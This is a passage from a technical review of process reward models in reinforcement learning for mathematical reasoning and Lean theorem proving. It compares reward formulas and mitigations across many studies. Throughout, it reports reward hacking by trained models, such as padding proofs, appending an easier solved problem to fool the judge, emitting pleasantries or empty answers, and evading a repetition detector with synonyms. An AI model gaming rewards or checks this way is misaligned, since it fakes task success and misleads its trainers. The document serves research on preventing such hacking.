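In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with known answers. Rewarding only the right answer raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the sum of a process reward model's step scores to that reward, accuracy was down to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems.

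In one attempt, the trained model was asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on. It wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and kept adding steps until they were single words or emoji. The last few scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but these still added to the total, which reached 146.42. By comparison, a correct answer earned 5 in the team's main training runs.

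Gao and colleagues trained the PRM on hard labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, with eight completions per step. A step like "Understand pattern" doesn't change the chance of success, and its label correctly records that success is still possible. So more accurate labels of the same kind would not have stopped the padding.

Two obvious fixes are to subtract a fixed penalty for each step and to normalise the reward by length. Gao and colleagues tried both on correct solutions to which they had added nonsense or repeated steps, and both methods could still rank the repetitive version above the original. The fixed penalty is hard to set. At 0.5 per step, a trivial step worth 0.95 still adds 0.45 to the total, while at 1 per step every honest step lowers the total and the prover does best by stopping early.

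They proposed two other repairs, which they called Clip and Delta. Clip picks a threshold η and pays

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

so that a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. With η = 0.8, the flawed proof in the table earns −0.6 with or without its padding, and the sound proof earns −0.1. The empty sentence earns 0, the highest possible total, so Clip needs an outcome reward beside it.

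Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing and the one before it keeps its full score. For the flawed proof this gives

0.9 − 0.9 = 0, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, 0.2, 0

Reinforcement learning credits a step with everything the attempt earns from that point on. These totals are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, so each step except the last is credited with its own score, even though the 0.7 seems to reward the step before the mistake. The whole attempt earns 0.9, the score of its first step, whatever its length, so a hundred easy steps no longer add up to a larger reward. An easy step still earns more credit than a risky one in the same place.

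With both repairs and the answer reward, the model reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point above training on answers alone. On the strongest model the team tried, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the full method raised MATH accuracy from 83.30% to 83.38%. In 2024, repairs like these could keep a PRM from ruining a training run, but the step scores themselves added little accuracy.

### Crediting the weakest step

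When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Training, however, used the sum of the step scores. *Stop Summation*, by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, argued that this mismatch was the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score in training too.

PURE assigns the lowest score as credit to the worst step and every step before it, since the earlier steps led the prover there. Steps after the worst one get 0 because they don't affect the lowest score. The two rules compare as follows for the flawed proof.

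| | Factor | Even factor | False claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Credit under PURE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The update then compares these credits with those from other attempts at the same problem, so a credit of 0.2 counts as negative if the other attempts received higher ones.

PURE gets this pattern out of ordinary training code by reweighting the scores before adding them:

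new score of step i = score i × exp(−score i / T) / (sum of exp(−score j / T) over all steps j)

A smaller constant T puts more weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, which the team used, the false claim gets 99.7% of the weight, and the new scores sum to 0.20.

In a nine-step solution from one of the team's training runs, the first three steps described a plan, and the next six tried to carry it out but went wrong. The team's PRM can give negative scores, and it gave them to the incorrect steps. Before comparison with other attempts, the sum gave the three planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and gave all six solution steps negative credit. Training on those credits teaches the model to plan without solving anything. Under PURE, all nine credits were negative, between −0.05 and −0.32, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

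Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared rewards from the PRM alone, from final answers alone, and from the PRM plus the answers to a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
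|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was around 30, well below the untrained model's. With PURE, the runs that used a PRM matched the MATH accuracy of the run trained on answers alone in about 30% of the training steps.

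The case against the sum is strong, but the gains over answer rewards are less certain. Of the 5-point lead that the mixed reward gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The table also reports the best checkpoint of each run, which hides the later decline of the PRM-only runs, all of which ended in reward hacking. In the one the team plotted, hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply.

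The models eventually answered problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, much like the empty sentence in the first table. This PRM scores steps from left to right without access to later ones, so a pleasantry doesn't count as a mistake if a solution might still follow. Having known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse, because a response with no answer earns no reward on those problems.

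The team also found a hack caused by the baseline rather than the minimum. In one variant, they subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from each step's reward, so an attempt with more steps lost more. The PRM used blank lines to identify steps, so the model stopped writing them. One resulting single-step solution placed a triangle wrongly on a grid and gave a median's length as √545 instead of 30.

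Checking answers still left some problems. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after the model first produced long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted these responses, which reinforced the repetition. The team tried giving a reward of 0 whenever a program detected repeated text, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program missed.

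### Three exploits in ScalePRM

The PRMs described so far output only a number for each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a PRM that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways of turning this output into a reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and three kinds of cheating appeared.

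The simplest design ignored the step marks and gave a reward of 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "yes". The model learned to attempt the problem and then append a different problem that it could already solve, along with the solution. The PRM gave the appended solution full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems dropped to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this with format rules that gave a response no reward unless it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed answer, and no text after the answer. A written proof has no boxed answer, so a similar rule for proofs would have to ensure that the judge grades an argument for the assigned theorem.

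Another design mixed in the share of steps marked correct. With k correct steps out of n, and y equal to 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", it paid

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

This is the mean rule with an outcome reward added, and the model diluted its mistakes by adding steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training later took 39, with simple additions spread over several steps. When the verdict is "no", two wrong steps out of 19 give a reward of 0.358, and two out of 39 give 0.379. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. If every attempt at a problem gets the same verdict, only the step scores separate them, and a gap of 0.02 between two attempts becomes advantages of −1 and +1.

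A third design, Selective Advantage, used the step marks as a filter. If an attempt did better than its group, training reinforced only the steps marked correct, and if it did worse, training discouraged only the steps marked incorrect. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this design also led to longer and longer solutions. The PRM judged these poorly and marked few steps as incorrect, so the filter had little effect.

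The fourth design, Global Step-Reward, divided each step's mark by the number of steps in its attempt, then compared the result with the average over all steps of all attempts. With this design, the model put its entire solution into one step. Suppose one attempt has ten correct steps, worth 0.1 each, and another has a single correct step, worth 1. The average over the eleven steps is about 0.18, so all ten steps of the first attempt are below average. Its opening step, which is credited with everything after it, gets −3.2, while the single step gets +3.2. The model therefore learns to avoid the attempt with separate steps that a judge can check, even though both attempts are fully correct.

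So similar models either padded their solutions or collapsed them into one step, depending on the formula for combining step scores. The surveys *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) both list these behaviors among the common reward hacks.

With the format rules in place, the simplest design reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. Rahman and colleagues compared the designs on three benchmarks. Selective Advantage did best at 44.0%, the verdict alone reached 41.1%, and averaging the step marks did worst. The PRM's step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mostly by improving its final verdict. When the team used a model trained to give a verdict without examining the steps, accuracy on the same three benchmarks was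 33.5%.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

A plain product can also penalize one mistake several times. If a PRM gives low scores to a false claim and to every line that relies on it, two scores of 0.2 become 0.04, and a long proof with one early mistake scores far lower than a short one with the same mistake.

The conditional reward model that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Linking Process to Outcome* avoids this, because its h(t) measures only the risk that step t spoils an attempt that was still sound. A conclusion that follows correctly from a false claim adds no new error, so its h can stay low. The reward is

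reward for step t = log(1 − h(t))

The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the model's estimated probability that the whole attempt is right. The formula comes from potential-based shaping, a classical technique. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, a step's reward is at most zero.

Suppose h is 0.1 for the three good steps of the flawed proof and 0.8 for the false claim. The rewards are −0.11, −0.11, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to about −1.93, the logarithm of 0.146. Five trivial steps with an h of 0.05 would lower the total by another 0.26. Padding therefore reduces the reward, but an honest proof also loses some for every step the model rates as uncertain.

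Zhang and colleagues trained the model on solutions labelled with whether the final answer was right and, if it wasn't, where the first error occurred. Labels for the final answer alone did not teach it to divide the blame well among the steps. When the model picked the best of 128 solutions to MATH problems, it scored 38.2% without the error locations, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them.

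They then used several reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking any answers. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.5% with the conditional rewards, 42.2% with PURE and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM. Training on true answers gave 43.7%. With the ordinary PRM, reward rose while accuracy fell, and a measure of repeated text came close to its maximum. This pattern did not appear with the conditional rewards.

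Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, and some of the margins amount to only a few questions. The biggest lead over PURE was on the 2024 AIME, 43.3% against 26.6%, which is five questions out of 30. Adding true answers to the conditional rewards lowered that score to 33.3%, which suggests a lot of noise. A model could also still game the reward by writing empty sentences, since a response with no errors can earn a total near 0, the maximum. This didn't happen in their runs, but it might in a longer run or with a stronger prover. Their labels also depend on final answers, which proof tasks don't have.

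### Partial credit for milestones

A trainer can list the results that a solution should reach and reward the prover once for each, instead of scoring whatever steps it writes. Repeating a step then adds no reward, provided the judge detects that the prover has already reached that result.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. A model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as finding the relationships between x and y and subtracting one for the solution x = y = 0, which a simple count includes twice.

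The milestones earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the right answer earned 1 in total. The weights rise because equal ones could teach a model to stop early. Clay and colleagues suggest, for example, that at 0.15 per milestone a model might stop after three milestones instead of risking the rest. They present this as a danger to design around, not a measured result.

Some invented odds show how it could happen. Suppose a model with three milestones can either stop and box a wrong guess or continue. If it continues, it finishes correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise repeats itself without finishing, which incurs a 0.3 deduction. With equal weights, stopping earns 0.45 and continuing earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.36 on average, so the model should stop. With the rising weights, stopping earns only 0.20. Continuing earns 0.25 on average, because the total can't drop below 0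 when the model fails, so the model should continue.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this one problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with milestones. The model had rarely reached the right answer, so it had few successes to learn from, but milestones let it learn from failed attempts too.

Another run came close to the failure that the weights were meant to prevent. Clay and colleagues trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct solution, then trained it with milestones. Its average reward rose to about 0.6 and stayed there, though the model never gave the right answer. They interpret this as partial relearning. But 0.6 is also exactly the reward for reaching all five milestones without the right answer, or for answering 118, which comes from counting x = y = 0 twice. The model was therefore receiving nearly all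 the partial credit available.

Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem and wrote the milestones knowing its solution, so the experiment shows what an accurate list can do but not how to obtain one. A list for proofs would also have to allow for different routes. Milestones taken from the standard proof of the n³ − n theorem would include factoring the expression into three consecutive integers. A valid proof by induction may never use this step, so it could score lower than an unfinished copy of the standard proof unless a judge of the whole argument could override the list.

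## Keeping step rewards from changing the best strategy

Added rewards can make padding a proof, stopping early or settling for partial credit a better strategy than solving the problem. Researchers ran into this long before language models, and in 1999 three of them proved that one kind of added reward can never change which strategy is best.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal.

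Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a bicycle moving along a few positions in a row. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a trainer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, that move gives 2, while a move back still gives −1. The bicycle can therefore go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each round, and after a few hundred rounds it has earned more than it would have by reaching the goal.

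Subtracting 3 from the reward for every move back fixes this. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

### Potentials and the telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a theorem. A potential is a function Φ that gives every state a number. On the bicycle, the state is the position. In a written proof, it is the problem together with the steps so far. A step from state s to state s′ earns the added reward

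F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. From here on γ is 1, so that all rewards count equally.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step in any state, and an optimal policy earns the highest average reward. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the trainer knows more about the task.

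The proof rests on a sum that collapses. Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its added rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Grouping these pairs gives

−Φ(s₀) + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T₋₁) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] + Φ(s_T)

The brackets are all zero, which leaves

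Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trainer sets the potential of every finished attempt to 0, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). All attempts at a theorem start from the same s₀, so they all lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Similarly, from any state s_t partway through an attempt, the remaining added rewards sum to −Φ(s_t) whatever the prover writes next, so the best next step stays the same.

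The progress scores described earlier have this form, with promise as the potential. For the n³ − n theorem, the promise started at 0.50. Suppose the proof with the false step has a promise of 0.20 after its third step. With the final potential set to 0, the added rewards are as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean proof | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.50 |
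| Proof with a false step | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

A good last step gets a step reward of −0.95 and the outcome reward of 1 at the same time, so it earns +0.05 overall, which is exactly its progress.

Cheating can return if the final potential is not set to 0. Suppose a PRM supplies the potential, and the prover can write a polished false proof that ends with a potential of 0.9. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, earning a reward of 1 and ending at 0.9. When it fails, it ends at 0.4. Ignoring the shared starting potential, the false proof earns 0.9 and the honest attempt averages 0.3 × 1.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.85. With the final potential set to 0, they earn 0 and 0.3. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits this fix to a 2017 paper by Grzes.

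The theorem doesn't require an accurate potential. Using a badly trained PRM that scores states as the potential could slow learning, but it could not change which policy is best. A good potential speeds up learning, and the ideal one equals the highest average reward obtainable from each state. Nobody knows that number for a real theorem, so *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the construction as a model for good step rewards in Lean, not a guarantee.

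### Paying for steps and taking the payment back

Most PRMs score each step separately and don't produce potential differences. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods that turn these scores into rewards with the same guarantee.

Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM, pays the step rewards and takes them back elsewhere in the same attempt. The simplest version from 2024 takes everything back at the last step. The 2026 version spreads the refund evenly, by subtracting the attempt's mean step score from each step:

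new reward for a step = score − mean score of the attempt

If the mean score of a solution's steps is subtracted from each step's score, the resulting step rewards add up to zero, so the total reward equals the outcome reward. For example, if a good step scores 1 and a right answer earns 1, a solution with a right answer earns a total of 1 regardless of how many good steps it contains.

| Attempt | Step scores | Outcome | Total before | Total after |
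|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, ten good steps | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right answer, three good steps | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Before the correction, the prover earns more reward by writing ten sound steps towards a wrong answer. Afterwards, the total reward depends only on the answer, but individual steps can still get different rewards. If the step scores are 1, 1, −1 and 1, subtracting their mean of 0.5 gives rewards of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, so the bad step stands out. If every step is good, each gets a reward of 0.

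The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts step rewards only when they would change which choice looks best. If a wrong attempt would earn as much as a right one, ADOPS lowers the wrong attempt's reward to just below the right one's. If a right attempt has earned less for its steps than the highest-scoring attempt, ADOPS adds the difference. In the case above, the right answer would get 7 extra points and finish with 11, while the wrong one would keep its 10.

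The original version, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), used trained networks to estimate how much reward of each kind was still to come. Forbes and colleagues could drop the networks for language models because what the model writes fully determines the next state, and the trainer can compare the finished attempts.

They tested both methods on the data behind *VersaPRM*, about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions from a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 or −1, and each attempt has a right or wrong answer. For each question, they found the attempts with the highest total reward. They then counted two kinds of error: right attempts that fall short of the highest total, and wrong attempts that reach it. The table gives both as shares of all attempts.

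| Reward | Right answers below the top (%) | Wrong answers at the top (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original step labels | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| Delta, the repair by Gao and colleagues | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| GRM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADOPS | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Many of the errors in the 44.8% are probably right attempts that scored below longer right ones, since a right attempt with five good steps counts as an error if another right attempt has eight. The 3.2% matters more, because only 10.6% of attempts reached the top and about three in ten of those were wrong.

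Delta's 13.5% may also overstate the danger. Delta's step rewards add up to the first step's score, so a wrong attempt can come top only if no right attempt at that question began with a good step. Since Delta ranked so few right answers below the top, most of the 13.5% probably comes from questions that no attempt got right.

GRM's zeros arise because its total equals the outcome reward, so it must rank right answers first. ADOPS gets its zeros by adjusting each total until the right answers lead. Forbes and colleagues rescored existing attempts and trained no model, so the table shows only that the incentive to cheat existed in these data and that both formulas remove it. It does not show whether a prover trained with either method learns faster, or goes longer without gaming the reward, than one trained on outcomes alone.

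### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers the optimal policy, which training would reach if it ran long enough and explored enough. No prover reaches that point, and the theorem doesn't cover what a prover learns before then. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some kinds of learner, potential-based rewards have the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each choice is. A misleading potential therefore acts like bad starting estimates, which the learner has to correct from experience. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* gives an example. If the trainer gives rewards throughout an attempt and subtracts them all at the end, the agent may at first learn that early states are good and late ones are bad, which would lead a prover to avoid the end of the proof.

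With mean-centring, the PRM has no effect on basic GRPO, because the centred step scores add nothing to an attempt's total and basic GRPO uses only the totals. The scores can help only if the update credits each step separately, usually with the reward the attempt earns from that step on.

Suppose two attempts begin with two bad steps, scored −1 each. The first attempt then takes one good step and reaches the right answer. The second takes eighteen good but useless steps and reaches a wrong answer. The table shows the credit for the third step, where the attempts first differ.

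| Continuation | Refund spread evenly | Refund at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One good step, right answer | 2.33 | 3 |
| Eighteen good steps, wrong answer | 3.60 | 2 |

The right answer leads by exactly the 1 point it earns when the refund comes at the end, but padding wins when the refund is spread evenly. The eighteen good steps raise the attempt's mean, which makes the first two steps look worse, but the prover has already written those and the third step's credit ignores them. The 2024 version of GRM avoided this by never subtracting a reward before giving it. Forbes and colleagues dropped that condition in 2026. Totals over whole attempts still come out right without the condition, but a trainer who credits each step by what follows it still needs it.

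GRPO's division by the standard deviation can do even more damage. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models as agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task. At each step, it also received a reward for predicting what it would observe next, equal to the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These step rewards telescope, and their total over an attempt could never exceed 0.1.

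With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model finished training with a success rate of 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without it. The agent learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, and its predictions became perfect. When all attempts at a task failed, the tiny prediction rewards accounted for much of the remaining difference in reward between steps. GRPO divided by the small standard deviation of these rewards, which produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller had no effect, because the standard deviation shrank with it.

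When Wang kept the prediction reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%. With both removed, it was 52.6%, so the prediction reward had not helped. The theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment, because the potential depended on the agent's predictions as well as the state of the task. But the same division would also stretch step rewards from a true potential, because it acts on the individual steps and not on their sum. *TACO* (2026), which uses a potential difference to train models to use tools, accordingly presents the theorem as an argument for the form of its reward and claims no guarantee for the full method.

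For written proofs, the biggest limitation is the outcome reward. The guarantee preserves whatever policy is best under that reward, including one that fools the judge. Suppose the judge accepts the circular proof of the n³ − n theorem, while a PRM correctly marks its second step as bad. If good steps score 1 and bad steps score −1, the circular proof earns 2 for its steps and the clean proof earns 4. Each also earns 1 for the verdict, so the clean proof leads by 2 points. After mean-centring, both proofs earn 1. ADOPS also makes them equal, because it treats every accepted attempt as equally good. Both methods assume that the verdict is right and the step scores are suspect, but in this example the judge is wrong and the PRM is right.

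### Comparing wrong attempts only with each other

Two designs from 2026 also give the outcome priority, but they rely on practical rules and not on the theorem. The first is PROGRS, by Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. It combines the usual GRPO advantage for the answer with a bonus from a PRM:

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × PRM bonus

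A correct attempt gets its full PRM score as a bonus. An incorrect attempt gets its score minus the average score of all incorrect attempts at the same problem. The bonuses for incorrect attempts therefore average zero, but those that score above the average still gain.

In one example, the model had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning was orderly, and the PRM gave it 0.736. Wrong attempts at this problem averaged 0.643, so the bonus was only 0.093.

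PROGRS also lowers a PRM score when scores fluctuate within a three-step window, on the theory that unstable scores indicate unstable reasoning.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem. PROGRS reached 74.9% accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, compared with 68.4% for training on outcomes alone. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%, so using the raw PRM scores was slightly worse than using no PRM. In runs with four attempts per problem, subtracting the same average from right and wrong attempts gave 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

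Their explanation for the improvement is doubtful. They argue that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every attempt, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. This changes the average update by removing a general push towards wrong answers, which seems to better explain why the method works.

PROGRS had mixed results when used to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It did best on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, but on the remaining three it trailed one of the two outcome-only runs. The largest gap was on AMC23, where PROGRS scored 57.0% and the outcome-only run scored 66.0%.

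### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes the second design, which does not use the PRM in most comparisons. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, the PRM also stays off. The step scores are used only when every answer is wrong and GRPO alone would provide no training signal.

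Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. A prover that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time. After one pass of ordinary GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still had no right answer on 39.9% of the MATH problems and 78.2% of a harder set.

When every attempt in a group is wrong, VeriGate credits each step with its own PRM score plus those of all later steps. It then subtracts the average credit over all steps of all attempts and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, including versions with and without the rule that limits the PRM to all-wrong groups.

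| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credits, on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting when the PRM's scores counted mattered far more than how they were combined. With the restriction, even the plain product beat training on outcomes. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but the average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and more than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC.

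They also checked for reward hacking on a set of hard problems by scoring the responses with a second PRM not used in training. A model trained on the product of step scores got 0.51 from its training PRM and only 0.03 from the second. The model trained with VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This suggests that VeriGate's model had learned less about getting high scores from one particular PRM. The two models gave right answers on only 1.7% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively.

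Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if all the step credits for a problem rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor, so a prover gains nothing from a phrase that lifts every credit equally. But their result doesn't cover extra steps, so padding can still help the prover. Take the flawed proof from the previous section, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and its padded copy with five more remarks at 0.95. If the two form an all-wrong group, the average credit is 3.62. The false claim has a credit of 1.1 in the short proof and 5.85 in the padded one, so training discourages it in the first and reinforces it in the second.

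VeriGate stops rewarding such padding on a problem as soon as one attempt succeeds. This is a sensible safeguard when a program can check the answer, but a judge of written proofs could trigger it by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts one proof out of eight on a theorem that the prover can't yet prove, VeriGate switches off the PRM and gives the bad proof an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

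## Proof assistants as judges of each step

A judge that accepts incorrect proofs undermines any reward scheme that puts the verdict above the step scores. Lean does this only when it has a bug or the statement was formalized wrongly. It also checks each tactic, so a trainer can get step labels from the same program that gives the verdict. But these labels show only whether a tactic is valid, and a valid tactic can still leave a goal that can't be proved.

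### What Lean reports about a tactic

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extracts four things from Lean's output: whether Lean accepted the proof, any error messages, the line each message refers to, and the remaining goal if the proof ran without errors but didn't finish.

Here is a failed attempt at the n³ − n theorem.

```
theorem six : ∀ n : ℤ, 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  intro n
  have h := Int.even_or_odd n
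  apply dvd_sub
  omega
  omega
```

The first tactic fixes an arbitrary integer n, and the second records that n is even or odd. The third replaces the goal with two new ones, that 6 divides n³ and that 6 divides n, using the fact that a number dividing two others also divides their difference. The prover then calls `omega`, an automated tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, on each goal. Both goals are false for n = 1, so `omega` can't prove them, and Lean reports an error on the fourth line.

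The attempt became hopeless on the third line, when the prover chose `apply dvd_sub`. Lean reports no error there because the inference is correct. If 6 divided both n³ and n, it would divide n³ − n. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun call a tactic locally sound if Lean runs it without error. Local soundness is validity in the sense used earlier, and it leaves out promise, which fell to zero on the third line.

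Kim and Yun found the same problem in a proof attempt by a model they had trained. The task, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find every function f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed because it can't reason about an unknown function. All the earlier tactics were valid, but they made no real progress towards a proof.

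### From error messages to rewards

Kim and Yun turn Lean's reports into rewards for training. Lean parses a proof into a tree, since one tactic can contain others. Kim and Yun list the tactics in the order they start, which is also the order the prover wrote them, and then give each one a score.

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole proof passes | 1 |
| The proof fails, and the tactic comes before the first error | −0.05 |
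| The proof fails, and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it | −0.10 |

A valid tactic earns a positive score only if the whole proof passes, so a prover can't collect reward by writing valid tactics without completing the proof.

Treating every step after the first error as failed is an old convention. Uesato and colleagues used it for human labels, and *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) used it to train a model on step labels from Lean. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), what counts as a correct step may be ambiguous once an earlier step is wrong.

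Kim and Yun go further and claim that no reasoning after an error can be valid. This seems too strong for Lean, where an error in the proof of one goal need not affect the proof of another. Acharya and colleagues tried automated tactics on proofs that Lean had rejected, either in place of the failing step or after the valid part. This completed 10 proofs by one model and 17 by another, with no new output from either model. Some of those proofs were probably sound after the error.

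The next part of the method is a baseline for difficulty. Kim and Yun subtract the share of attempts at the theorem that passed:

tactic advantage = score − share of attempts that passed

They add this to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the first one is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`. The name largely determines what happens next in the proof.

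Suppose the prover makes four attempts at the n³ − n theorem, as in Kim and Yun's training runs, and one passes. The baseline is 0.25, and the ordinary advantage is +1.73 for the proof that passed and −0.58 for each of the others. The failed attempt above gets the following credit.

| Tactic | Score | Tactic advantage | Total at first token | Total at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intro n` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
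| `have h := …` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| `apply dvd_sub` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| `omega` (first error) | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| `omega` | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

The tactic that caused the failure gets the same credit as the harmless `intro n`. In the attempt that passed, every tactic gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, which brings the total at its first token to +2.48. The score for `intro n` therefore depends on how the rest of the proof turns out, which is one reason the shaping theorem does not cover this reward.

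Lean's check of individual tactics accounts for only 0.05 of these totals. It matters more when all four attempts fail, because the ordinary advantage is zero and only the tactic scores remain. But the scores for valid and invalid tactics are both negative, so training still discourages valid tactics, though half as strongly as invalid ones.

### Whether padding pays

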